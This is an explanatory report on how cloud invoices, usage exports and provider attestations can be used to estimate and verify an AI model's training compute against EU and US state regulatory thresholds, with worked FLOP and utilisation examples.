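# Cloud Billing Records and Provider Attestations as Evidence of Training Compute

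## What is being confirmed, and why ask the cloud provider?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is a rough measure of the size of a training effort, and several laws now attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount. The figure normally comes from the developer, which may have reasons to prefer a high or low number, and outsiders cannot read it off the finished model. However, many developers train on chips rented from a cloud provider, which keeps records of what it supplied and charged. Those records, and any statement the provider will sign about its customer's usage, are evidence about the developer's figure from another party.

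### The units

Training compute is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on numbers with a decimal point, so adding up twenty prices on a receipt takes nineteen FLOP. FLOP/s is a rate, the number of FLOP a computer performs each second. A laptop that trains a small model for an hour at 10^12 FLOP/s uses 3.6 × 10^15 FLOP of training compute. The same laptop would have to run for more than 300,000 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, the amount at which European law presumes that a model may pose a systemic risk.

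Developers working at that scale use accelerators, which are chips built for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips. The closest household equivalent is the graphics card in a gaming computer. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres that house tens of thousands of accelerators, and gives the up-front cost of building them as one reason developers often rent.

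Renting adds a third unit, the accelerator-hour, which is one accelerator allocated to a customer for one hour, whether or not it is busy. A customer who rents eight accelerators from noon on Monday to noon on Tuesday has used 192 accelerator-hours, even if the chips sat idle all night.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak FLOP/s that a workload achieves. Nvidia's H100 has a peak of roughly 10^15 FLOP/s for the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. If it performs 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s on a training job, its utilisation is about 40 per cent. A chip can run a job without a break and still have a utilisation of 40 per cent, because it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

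### Who falls under a threshold

In the European Union the number that matters most is 10^25 FLOP. A general-purpose model above it counts, by presumption, as having "high impact capabilities", and the quantity to compare with the threshold, in the wording of the European Commission's *Article 51*, is "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training". The developer must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, set out in a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre. (The AI Act's own word for the company behind a model is "provider". A cloud provider is, in most cases, a different company.)

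These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. The regulation that amended the AI Act on 27 July 2026 gave companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk systems, but it did not suspend or defer the obligations on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The Commission can change the threshold by delegated act. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that the Commission had not committed to one, and that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

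American state laws use a figure ten times higher. The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which has applied since 1 January 2026, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that the New York State Senate's rewritten *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, although some of its duties start only in 2028.

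All three states define a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a broadly trained model suited to many tasks) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. A company that builds a new release on last year's model must therefore also count last year's operations, and the relevant bills may cover several years. All three states also reserve their heavier duties for a "large frontier developer", one whose group had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

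The New York and Illinois statutes do not list a compute figure among the items that covered developers must disclose. Under the New York State Senate's text, a transparency report must give the developer's website, a means of contact, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use. Large developers must also include summaries of their risk assessments. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the same items. New York also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement. The statute itself names only identity, addresses, ownership and contact persons, but the office that receives the statement may prescribe its contents and so could require a compute figure.

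In these states, developers decide for themselves whether they are above the 10^26 threshold. A company that says nothing is in effect claiming to be below it, and nobody has a compute figure to check. Illinois requires independent audits from 2028, but only for large frontier developers, and the audits cover compliance with the act's safety duties. A developer that wrongly decides it is not a large frontier developer would not get this audit.

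Erben and colleagues likewise distinguish checking the amount of compute that a developer declares for a training run from checking that the developer has left no run undeclared. A cloud provider's records could help with both checks. The second is harder because it requires proof that no undeclared run took place.

The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update these definitions. The department must consider "external verifiability", with a stated preference for definitions that parties other than the developer can verify. A FLOP threshold meets that description only if someone outside the company holds usable evidence.

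The closer a model's training compute is to the 10^26 FLOP threshold, the more precise the evidence needs to be. A record accurate to within a factor of two is enough to show that a model trained with 5 × 10^26 FLOP is above the threshold, but not enough for one trained with 1.2 × 10^26. Borderline cases should become more common for a while. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* puts the number of models above 10^26 FLOP at a handful, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030.

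The US federal government once went further. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, set reporting requirements for developers and started to bring in cloud companies, which were to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. It matters now mainly because much of the writing on cloud providers as a source of evidence, including the 2024 paper by Heim and colleagues, used it as the working example.

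### Why the provider's records look attractive

Relying on developers' own reports is a problem for regulators because, as Heim and colleagues point out, companies have growing incentives to obfuscate. A cloud provider's billing record is a better starting point because a second company made it in order to be paid, usually month by month and before anyone asked whether a particular model had crossed a threshold. The provider loses revenue if it records too few hours, and the customer has reason to dispute a bill for too many.

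That argument is sound, but only for the facts on which payment depends. If a customer pays by the hour, both sides have a reason to get the hours right, but neither has any reason to make sure the bill is correct about what the hours were used for. A month of training can cost the same as a month of inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests) on the same chips.

The argument also needs the cloud provider and the developer to be separate companies with separate interests. Some developers own their data centres, so the supplier and the customer are the same firm. Others have close ties to the cloud company that serves them. Heim and colleagues give OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's with Amazon and Google as examples, and they want any rules to cover computing that a company supplies to itself. Such rules would produce records from these firms, but the records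 would still not be independent.

*Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, much as banks keep records and verify identities under anti-money-laundering rules, or airlines keep passenger records and deny boarding when the rules require it. The paper describes four roles for providers. As securers, they protect models and infrastructure from theft and attack, and as enforcers, they restrict a customer's access to computing when the customer breaks the rules. The other two roles bear directly on training compute. As record keepers, providers collect and maintain high-level information about usage, such as how much computing each customer consumed. As verifiers, they actively check who the customer is, what kind of work it is running, and whether its reports are true. The paper's examples of verification include confirming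 that a developer has complied with mandatory reporting above a compute threshold.

Record keeping is close to what a provider already does, since it needs the data for billing and running its service. Verification is quite different because the provider must reach a conclusion about a customer and vouch for that conclusion.

Heim and colleagues argue that providers can tell whether a workload is large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it consumed, from information that they largely hold already and that is not confidential to the customer. They write that existing data "likely" lets providers develop techniques for classifying and measuring workloads, but they do not claim that any provider has techniques that work, and they list resistance to deliberate evasion among the unsolved problems. Providers cannot determine finer details, such as what data a developer trained on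 or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Erben and colleagues are similarly cautious, writing that compute providers can "potentially" verify usage without seeing proprietary information.

### Invoice, usage export, signed statement

People who speak of "the cloud records" tend to run together three things that differ in origin and purpose.

An invoice is a demand for payment that gives a period and an amount. A usage export is a machine-readable file from the provider that lists each resource the customer used, with the period, the quantity and the charge. The provider produces both in the ordinary course of business, independently of AI regulation.

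An attestation is a signed statement, written at someone's request, in which the provider declares that specified facts about a customer's usage are true, for instance that it allocated no more than a certain number of accelerator-hours to the customer between two dates. It can address the exact question at issue, which an invoice almost never does. The provider can also base it on telemetry, the measurements of power draw, chip activity and network traffic that it collects while operating its systems. But the provider writes it knowing what is at stake and who will read it, so it lacks the main advantage of a bill. Whether anyone can oblige a provider to sign one is a separate legal question.

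### From money to FLOP

None of this evidence is in the unit the laws use. To get from a payment to training compute, a checker has to work out several intermediate quantities, and each step needs its own support. The figures below describe an invented developer that pays $60 million to reserve 10,000 accelerators for 100 days.

| Quantity | Invented figure | What can break the step from the row above |
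|---|---|---|
| Money paid | $60 million | (starting point) |
| Capacity reserved | 10,000 accelerators for 100 days, or up to 24 million accelerator-hours | Discounts, credits or payment in shares hide the real price per hour |
| Hours allocated | 22 million | The provider delivers some chips late |
| Hours busy | 18 million | Chips fail, or wait for engineers to start a job |
| Hours spent on training | 12 million | The developer uses some chips to serve its users |
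| Hours spent on this model | 6 million | Other models and unrelated experiments take a share |
| Training compute | 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP | The checker has to know or assume the utilisation |

The last row assumes chips with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s and a utilisation of 40 per cent. On those assumptions, the model stays under the European threshold. A checker who had only the contract and assumed that every reserved hour went into this one model would start from the same genuine payment, calculate 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and conclude that the developer was well over the threshold.

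Any of the steps can fail on its own. An invoice may be authentic and the count of allocated hours exact, while the share of those hours that went to this model is a guess. Better evidence about the invoice does not improve that guess. Small errors also compound. A checker who overestimates by 10 per cent at each of the six steps between the payment and the FLOP figure ends up 77 per cent too high.

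Most of the failures in the table make a payment look like more training than took place. A payment can also look like less training than took place, for a reason not in the table. If the invented developer had also rented chips from a second provider, or owned some, the six million hours would be only part of the compute used to train the model, and the first provider's files wouldn't show the rest.

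## What do cloud invoices and usage exports record?

A monthly cloud invoice typically gives one total for each service, such as computing, storage or databases, so it provides little information about training. Suppose the invented developer with 10,000 reserved accelerators rents them from Amazon Web Services (AWS). Its invoice for 30 days might show $19 million for "Elastic Compute Cloud", the AWS service for renting machines. About $18 million of that would be for accelerators and the rest for ordinary servers that run the company's website, but the invoice would show only the total.

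The usage export separates them, with a row for each resource in each period. A resource can be a single instance, which is a rented machine that may hold several accelerators. Google Cloud's *Structure of Detailed data export* describes hourly rows for all services, so a machine that runs all month has hundreds of rows. AWS (2025) also offers hourly detail for individual machines. At eight accelerators per machine, the invented developer has 1,250 machines, which would generate three million hourly rows in 100 days.

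Each provider designed its own columns, so the same quantity has several names. The hours a machine ran appear under `UsageAmount` at AWS and `usage.amount` at Google. In FOCUS's *FinOps Open Cost and Usage Specification* (2026), the common name is `ConsumedQuantity`. FOCUS is a Linux Foundation project that develops this open billing format, mainly for companies that want to track their cloud spending and divide it among departments.

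Providers follow the FOCUS format unevenly. According to Microsoft's *Conformance summary*, a preview of Azure's FOCUS 1.2 data leaves out the columns for capacity reservations, a product's technical details and the availability zone (the part of a region where a machine sits). Microsoft suggests workarounds for the first two. Nebius, a specialist AI cloud, includes a column for technical details, but it may be empty. A checker comparing several providers therefore can't assume that every file contains the same information.

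### One row, worked through

The invented row below uses AWS's name for a machine and FOCUS's cost categories. It covers a whole month for brevity; an hourly export would split the same information into 720 rows.

| Field | Invented value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Resource identifier | i-0a1b2c3d | One particular machine |
| Account | research-04 | The customer's sub-account that ran it |
| Region | us-west-2 | AWS's data centres in Oregon |
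| Instance type | p5.48xlarge | The model of machine |
| GPU count | 8 | GPUs in the machine |
| Charge period | 1 September to 1 October 2026, 00:00 UTC | The end time is exclusive, so this is exactly 30 days |
| Consumed quantity | 720 hours | How long the customer had the machine |
| List cost | $36,000 | 720 hours at the published price |
| Effective cost | $21,600 | The cost after discounts, with a share of any upfront fee |
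| Billed cost | $0 | What this row adds to the invoice |
| Commitment status | Used | A prepaid commitment covered these hours |

An eight-GPU machine billed for 720 hours provides 5,760 accelerator-hours. To calculate this, a checker needs only the quantity, the unit and the number of accelerators per machine, not the price.

The three costs show why the price is a poor substitute. The customer paid for the whole year in January, so September's usage adds nothing to September's invoice, and a checker who looked for training in the billed amounts would find none. Effective cost assigns the prepayment to the periods when the usage occurred, which here works out at $3.75 per accelerator-hour, against $6.25 at list price. FOCUS also has a contracted cost, which reflects negotiated prices but not commitment discounts.

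The resource identifier is less certain to be there than the table suggests, because customers decide whether to include it, according to AWS's *Line item details*. Without it, a monthly row of 720 hours could be one machine for 30 days or 30 machines for one day. The accelerator-hours are the same in both cases, but a checker can't tell how many chips ran at once.

Units are another source of error. FOCUS's *SKU Price Details* defines the GPU count as the number of GPUs in one pricing unit. If the provider prices an eight-GPU machine by the machine-hour, the count is eight and the checker multiplies the quantity by it. If the provider prices by the GPU-hour, the count is one and the quantity is already 5,760, so a checker who multiplies by eight again gets 46,080. Google's examples give machine time in seconds, which would make the same month of GPU time 20,736,000 GPU-seconds. Google also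 lists a machine's processor cores, memory and GPUs on separate rows, so only the GPU rows belong in the sum. AWS also has a "normalised" usage column, which weights hours by machine size for discount purposes. In that column, an hour on a 32xlarge machine counts as 256 units, however many accelerators it has.

### Which chip was it?

The row doesn't need to include the chip model because the instance type implies it, and the checker can look up the type in the provider's product catalogue. Amazon's p5.48xlarge has eight Nvidia H100s, the p5en.48xlarge has eight of the later H200s, and the p5.4xlarge has one H100. Azure's names are easier to read (ND96isr_H100_v5 is a machine with eight H100s), while Google's a3-highgpu-8g includes the number of GPUs but not the model.

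Accelerator-hours are harder to work out for Amazon's and Google's own chips, because FOCUS defines a standard entry for the number of GPUs but none for TPUs or Trainium chips. Providers must add their own entry or rely on the product name. A trn2.48xlarge machine at AWS has 16 Trainium2 chips, so 720 hours on it come to 11,520 accelerator-hours, twice as many as on the eight-GPU machine. Google rents TPUs in groups called slices, and the number at the end of a slice's name changes meaning between generations. A v6e-8 slice has eight chips, but a v5p-8 slice has four, because the v5p number counts processing cores and each chip has two. A 720-hour month is therefore 5,760 accelerator-hours on the v6e slice and 2,880 on the v5p slice.

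Cloud invoices and usage exports record chip-hours, which count an hour on an old chip the same as an hour on a new one.

### What "used" means in a bill

An export can show two kinds of commitment. With a commitment discount, the customer promises to spend or use a certain amount in return for a lower price. With a capacity reservation, the provider sets machines aside. FOCUS has separate columns for the two, and either kind can be marked "Used" or "Unused".

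The capacity columns are more useful for training compute. Since November 2025, AWS has labelled the rows of its main export that relate to reserved machines, including those for Capacity Blocks for ML, its product for booking accelerators. AWS's *Capacity reservation columns* lists four possible labels: Reserved, Cancelling, Used and Unused. Google also marks unused reservations. In one of its worked examples, two projects sharing a reservation use 14,551 and 7,347 seconds of processor time in a day, and 7,936 seconds (27 per cent of the total) go unused. For Azure, Microsoft's workaround is to treat a row as unused when it names the reservation, rather than a machine, as the resource.

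Labels like these let a checker exclude the hours when reserved capacity went unused, which is a large improvement on the contract alone. But in FOCUS's *Capacity Reservation Status*, "Used" means that the charge is for consumption of the reservation, so the customer had a machine running in the reserved slot, whether or not it was busy. Some large contracts also charge a fixed fee and produce no hourly rows to label.

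### What has no column

AWS's *Cost and Usage Report (CUR) 2.0* has 125 possible columns, which cover the bill, the product, the price, the discounts and the quantity. Neither AWS's line-item fields nor Google's detailed export records how busy a chip was, which program it ran, which model the program trained, or how many FLOP it performed.

The files don't record FLOP because they are made for managing costs. FOCUS's design principles require a use case for every column, and the use cases are tasks such as budgeting and dividing costs. A company can charge its research department for a machine without knowing the machine's FLOP.

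The provider may have some of the missing information elsewhere. Heim and colleagues found that some providers collect telemetry on chip activity, but that providers do not typically collect the customer's code, data or training settings. They also note that knowing which machines can communicate with each other helps to establish whether they could have worked on the same job. An export indicates this only roughly, by listing the region and sometimes the zone. It does not show whether 1,250 machines in Oregon trained one model together or 1,250 models separately.

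Customers can attach their own labels to machines and projects, and Google copies these into its billing export. If a developer labeled every machine in a training run with the model's name, a checker could add up the hours for that model. However, the label is the developer's own claim, even though it appears in the provider's file. Google's export also shows a label only for usage after the date the customer applied it, so a label added halfway through a run doesn't cover the first half. Customers can choose some resource names too. A sensible checker would treat labels as the developer's evidence, unlike the quantity and machine type, which come from the provider.

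### Can the customer change the record?

Heim and colleagues reviewed the categories of data that providers hold and asked whether customers could falsify each one to avoid monitoring. Providers already collect technical billing data, such as hardware type and hours of use, and the reviewers judged that altering it would be "highly difficult or impossible" for customers. Customers can potentially fake much of their identity data, including names and addresses. The row for the invented machine would therefore be good evidence that somebody used 5,760 accelerator-hours, but somewhat weaker evidence of who was behind the account.

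The finding is plausible because the meter runs on the provider's systems, and the provider would lose revenue if customers could lower its readings. But the finding is based on interviews, privacy policies and other public information from a sample of large and small providers, not on attempts to tamper with a meter. Heim and colleagues also note that no major provider publishes its exact procedures for allocating, measuring and invoicing usage. They reason that every provider must have internal controls that record usage accurately, but outsiders have to take that on trust. For example, outsiders cannot tell from published documents when metering starts on a machine that fails during start-up.

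The finding also applies to the record that the provider holds, but a regulator or auditor usually receives a copy from the developer. A usage export is an ordinary data file, so anyone can open it in a spreadsheet and change a figure from 720 to 360, and the altered file would look exactly like a real one.

The simplest remedy is for the provider to send the file directly to the checker. Ordinary exports do not work this way. AWS regularly sends them to online storage that the customer nominates, and if the customer controls that storage, it can replace a file after it arrives. Google loads its standard and detailed exports into the customer's own database, where the customer can delete records. Google's FOCUS export is better for this purpose because it goes into an "immutable" dataset, according to Google Cloud's *Structure of FOCUS data export*. A checker with permission to read that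 dataset would see what Google wrote there. Google still classes the FOCUS export as a preview.

The customer can also give the checker a read-only login to the billing account, which lets the checker view the billing pages, run reports and take the figures directly from the provider's system. But the customer chooses which account to open. A billing account can contain many sub-accounts, and a login to one of them shows only part of the usage.

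Digital signatures let a checker test whether a file has been altered after passing through the customer. The provider computes a short fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can then recompute the fingerprint and check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if even one digit has changed. AWS offers this for CloudTrail, its log of the requests that users make in an account, such as starting or stopping a machine. CloudTrail does not count billable hours, but a machine's start and stop times should roughly agree with the hours on the usage export. A signature proves who issued a file and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the provider metered the usage correctly.

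None of these methods detects a file that is genuine but incomplete. AWS (2023) introduced exports that let customers choose the columns and filter the rows, so a developer could have AWS deliver a file that leaves out one sub-account. The usual test for missing rows is to check that the billed costs add up to the invoice total, as they should under the FOCUS rules. But the invented row above has a billed cost of $0, so a developer could drop it and every other prepaid hour without changing the total. To catch this, the checker needs to see the filter or compare the hours in the file with the amount of the commitment.

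### Corrections and errors

An export can also change after the month ends. AWS leaves the invoice number blank until the report is final, which AWS's *Column Definitions* puts at around the 6th or 7th of the following month, and may still update the report if it later applies a credit or refund for that month. At Google, usage that a service reports late can move to the next month's invoice, so the September invoice may not match September usage. To measure training compute, the checker should select rows by time of use and record the export date, because a later export may differ.

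Providers sometimes make metering mistakes. Google says that errors in its billing data are rare but gives no rate. Its export has a code for each kind of adjustment, including corrections to misreported usage or wrong prices, goodwill payments, and compensation when a service falls below its promised standard. Only corrections to usage should change the count of accelerator-hours. A refund for an outage, for example, lowers the customer's bill without changing its hours.

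Google corrects an error by adding rows and leaves the original invoice unchanged. If the hypothetical machine had run for 700 hours instead of 720, the corrected export would contain the original row of 720, a row of minus 720 and a new row of 700. These rows add up to the correct total of 700 machine-hours, or 5,600 accelerator-hours. Someone who filtered out the negative row as a refund would count 1,420 machine-hours, or 11,360 accelerator-hours, about twice the true figure.

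### How far back the files go

A model's training compute can include work from earlier years, because the American state laws count the original training run along with later modifications. The exports may not go back that far. Google Cloud's *Understand the Cloud Billing data tables in BigQuery* says that when a customer first switches on an export, the data starts at the beginning of the previous month at the earliest, and in some storage locations only on that day. Data may be missing for periods when the customer had switched the export off, and Google can't restore records that the customer deletes. AWS will fill a new export with up to 36 months of past data if the customer asks its support staff.

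Google deletes rows from the immutable FOCUS table after two years. It advises customers who want a longer history to copy the data to their own table, but the copy is not protected against editing. The provider's own accounts are a better source for older training runs, since Heim and colleagues say providers typically keep them for as long as regulation or their business requires.

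## How do accelerator-hours become a training-compute figure?

To turn accelerator-hours into training compute, a checker multiplies them by the chip's peak speed and by the share of that speed the job achieved:

FLOP = accelerators × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation

The usage export supplies the first two terms together, since an accelerator-hour is one accelerator for 3,600 seconds. The chip maker publishes the peak. Neither source gives the utilisation, so the checker has to get it from the developer, measure it or guess. The checker also has to decide which hours to count, and that choice can change the answer even more than the utilisation does.

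### The European Commission's method

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in an annex to its guidelines for general-purpose AI models, calling it the "hardware-based approach". The formula is C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L the duration in seconds, H the peak performance per chip and U the average utilisation. If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. If the chips are of different types, the developer averages their peaks, weighted by the number of chips of each type. A checker with a usage export can instead calculate each type separately.

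The Commission has applied the formula with little more than a count of hours. In one example in the annex, the developer of an unnamed language model had published a total of 370,000 hours on H100s. The Commission assumed 50 per cent utilisation and arrived at 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. At 30 per cent, the same hours would have given about 4 × 10^23 FLOP.

Developers may instead estimate training compute from the model's design. For many language models, it is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (fragments of text) in the training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (the forward pass) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters (the backward pass). For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues give 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP using this formula and 4.06 × 10^25 using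 a more detailed calculation. Cloud records don't show the number of parameters or tokens, so a checker needs the developer's cooperation to use this method.

Whichever method a developer chooses, the Commission expects the developer to document its assumptions and to give an estimate that is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30 per cent of the reported figure. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25, just over the European threshold, and still have met the standard. The *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies, mentions a tolerance of 5 per cent, but only for arithmetic shortcuts such as ignoring minor parts of the model's design.

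An outsider would struggle to estimate training compute to within 30 per cent. Even if the hours and peak throughput are exact, a checker who assumes 30 per cent utilisation will be within that margin only if the true utilisation is between 21 and 39 per cent.

### 100 million H100-hours

About 46,000 H100s running for 90 days supply 100 million accelerator-hours. The H100's peak speed is 989 teraFLOP/s, or 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s, in the 16-bit number format BF16. At that speed, 100 million hours would give 3.56 × 10^26 FLOP, so the run passes the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP only if its utilisation exceeds about 28 per cent.

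| Utilisation | All hours spent on training | Half the hours spent on training |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 30% | 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP | 5.3 × 10^25 FLOP |
| 40% | 1.42 × 10^26 FLOP | 7.1 × 10^25 FLOP |

Only two of the six results are above 10^26. If half the hours went to something else, utilisation would have to exceed 56 per cent for the run to exceed 10^26. But all six results are more than four times the European threshold of 10^25, so a checker who knew that at least half the hours went into one model would need only a rough idea of the utilisation to determine whether the run exceeded that threshold.

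The peak of 989 teraFLOP/s is for "dense" arithmetic, in which the chip does every multiplication. Nvidia's data sheet also lists a figure twice as high for models in which half the parameters are zero in a regular pattern, which lets the chip skip multiplying by those zeros. A checker who used the higher figure for an ordinary training run would double the compute estimate.

### What utilisation do developers achieve?

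Erben and colleagues, citing a 2022 source, put typical utilisation for training language models at 20 to 60 per cent. More recent evidence suggests figures in the lower half of that range or below it. The Information reported that xAI, which had about 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, was achieving around 11 per cent, according to a person who had seen the figure in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival firm called that appallingly low, but said that most of xAI's competitors struggled to exceed 40 per cent.

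At 11 per cent utilisation, the 100 million hours in the example would produce 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP. But the xAI figure is second-hand, covers only a few weeks, and seems to describe the company's chips in general rather than one large training run. A final run should have higher utilisation because its engineers have a strong incentive to keep the chips busy.

These ranges are too wide for the European standard. A single estimate can be within 30 per cent of every value in a range only if the top of the range is less than about 1.9 times the bottom, and in a range of 20 to 60 per cent the top is three times the bottom. A checker who has exact hours but only a typical utilisation would therefore need the developer's own utilisation figure, or measurements from the provider, to be as accurate as the Commission asks developers to be.

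The developer's utilisation figure has to cover the same hours as the bill. An engineer might truthfully report 40 per cent for the periods when the run was making progress, but if the chips were idle for a quarter of the billed time, the average over the billed hours is 30 per cent. The gap may be small for a well-managed final run. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that chip failures every three hours during Llama 3's training lowered utilisation by only about 1 per cent. The gap is likely to be larger for research, which The Information describes as bursts of activity followed by quieter periods while researchers study the results.

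A measurement taken on the chip can also be too high. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results and calculate them again later. Both the European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum exclude these repeated operations from training compute. If a developer repeated the whole forward pass, the chip would perform about eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, so a count of all its operations would be a third too high. The formula should use "model FLOP utilisation", which counts only the operations that the model's design requires.

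The formula also gives a simple test of a developer's claim. If a developer declares 2 × 10^25 FLOP for a model and the provider's records show 100 million H100-hours, the implied utilisation is below 6 per cent. The claim could still be true, since the developer may have spent most of the hours on other work, but the developer should be able to say what that work was.

### The effect of number format

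Chips calculate faster with shorter numbers. Moving from a 16-bit format to FP8, an 8-bit format, typically doubles a chip's peak speed, which brings an H100 to nearly 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The European Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both count every operation equally, regardless of precision, so a developer that switches to FP8 can reach a threshold with fewer hours. In the example, 100 million H100-hours in FP8 would pass 10^26 FLOP at a utilisation of 14 per cent.

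DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a useful case because its technical report gives enough detail to calculate the compute both ways. DeepSeek reported using 2.664 million Nvidia H800 GPU-hours for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. The H800 has the same peak as the H100 but slower connections between chips. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the design-based formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Over the reported hours, that is about 35 per cent of the BF16 peak, or 17 per cent of the FP8 peak.

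DeepSeek did most of the heavy arithmetic in FP8. If a checker used the FP8 peak but assumed 35 per cent utilisation, which is typical of 16-bit training, they would calculate 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP, twice the design-based figure. The peak and the utilisation have to refer to the same format, and a bill doesn't show which format the customer used. Many runs also mix formats. When jobs in different formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak for the format with the fewest bits, and accept that this may overstate the total.

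### Why reinforcement learning lowers the figure

After pre-training, developers increasingly use reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training favours the better ones. Generating the attempts is a form of inference. The model generates one token at a time, and the chip has to fetch parameters from memory at each step, so it spends much of its time waiting for data.

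In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026) therefore use lower utilisation for reinforcement learning than for pre-training. They use 15 to 35 per cent for pre-training on H800s. For reinforcement learning, the main text gives 5 to 20 per cent and the appendix gives 1 to 10 per cent. All of these figures are assumptions, and the disagreement between the two reinforcement-learning ranges is a fair indication of how little outsiders know about utilisation.

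Suppose that 60 million of the 100 million H100-hours went to pre-training at 35 per cent utilisation and 40 million to reinforcement learning at 10 per cent. The total would be 8.9 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold. Reinforcement learning would account for 40 per cent of the hours but 16 per cent of the FLOP. A checker who applied the pre-training utilisation to all the hours would get 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP and put the model above the threshold. A single utilisation figure for the whole bill becomes less reliable as reinforcement learning takes a larger share of the work.

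### Theoretical and empirical budgets

Heim and colleagues call the amount of computing available to a customer its "compute budget" and describe two ways to estimate it. To calculate a theoretical budget, the provider adds up the peak performance of the accelerators in the machines it has allocated, then multiplies the total by the time they were available and by an assumed utilisation. It can do this with billing data it already has.

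An empirical budget uses telemetry instead. Counters inside an accelerator can record how many instructions it executed, and providers can measure the data moving in and out of its memory. Power draw is a less reliable measure. A busy chip draws much more power than an idle one, but power does not rise in proportion to the number of operations, so the provider would have to calibrate power readings for each type of chip.

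Both budgets cover everything the customer ran, whether that was one large training run, ten small ones or inference. Because no single run can use more compute than the customer's total, Heim and colleagues treat the total as an upper bound on any one workload, even when the workload is unknown. They also treat empirical measurements as upper bounds, because a provider cannot be sure that every operation on a chip contributed to a particular job.

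The theoretical figure is an upper bound only if the assumed utilisation is at least as high as the real one. A checker who assumes 34 per cent when the developer achieved 45 per cent underestimates the compute. It is safest to assume 100 per cent of the chip's peak throughput, in the fastest number format the developer might have used. The Frontier Model Forum describes its hardware method this way, multiplying chip-days by the chip's peak throughput, and suggests it for a first look at which models need closer attention.

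This makes bills more useful for ruling out a large run than for proving that one took place. Even at peak throughput, reaching 10^26 FLOP takes 28 million H100-hours in BF16 or 14 million in FP8. A customer that used 10 million H100-hours at a provider, and no other accelerators there, cannot have trained a model with 10^26 FLOP on that provider's machines. A customer that used 100 million H100-hours could have trained such a model, or twenty smaller ones instead.

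Theoretical budgets can help a provider decide which customers deserve a closer look. Heim and colleagues write in a footnote that a customer would need around 60,000 H100s for 90 days, at 34 per cent utilisation, to reach 10^26 operations. That is more chips than necessary at the H100's BF16 peak of 989 teraFLOP/s. Sixty thousand chips supply 129.6 million accelerator-hours in 90 days, which at that peak and 34 per cent utilisation come to about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. About 38,000 chips would be enough to reach 10^26 in the same period. A provider that used 60,000 chips for 90 days as its cut-off would overlook a customer with 50,000 H100s, which could pass the threshold in about 69 days at the same utilisation.

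### How many of the hours go into the final model?

Most of an AI developer's computing goes to work other than the training runs that produce its released models. The best-known estimate is for OpenAI in 2024, when the company owned little computing hardware and relied on Microsoft's data centres. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's cloud compute spending from press reports and Epoch's own estimates of individual training runs.

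| OpenAI's cloud compute in 2024 | Estimated spending |
|---|---|
| Final training runs of released models | about $0.5 billion |
| Other research and development | about $4.5 billion |
| Inference | $1.8 billion |

Final runs account for about 7 per cent of the total and about 10 per cent of research and development spending. The rest of the research and development spending went to experiments, synthetic data (model-generated training material), models OpenAI never released, and similar work.

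The numbers are approximate. They come from documents OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. The reports put research compute at $1 billion after spreading the cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which gives $2 billion for the work done in 2024. TechSpot later reported accounts that put OpenAI's total research and development spending that year, including staff, at $7.81 billion, which is at least compatible with $5 billion for compute.

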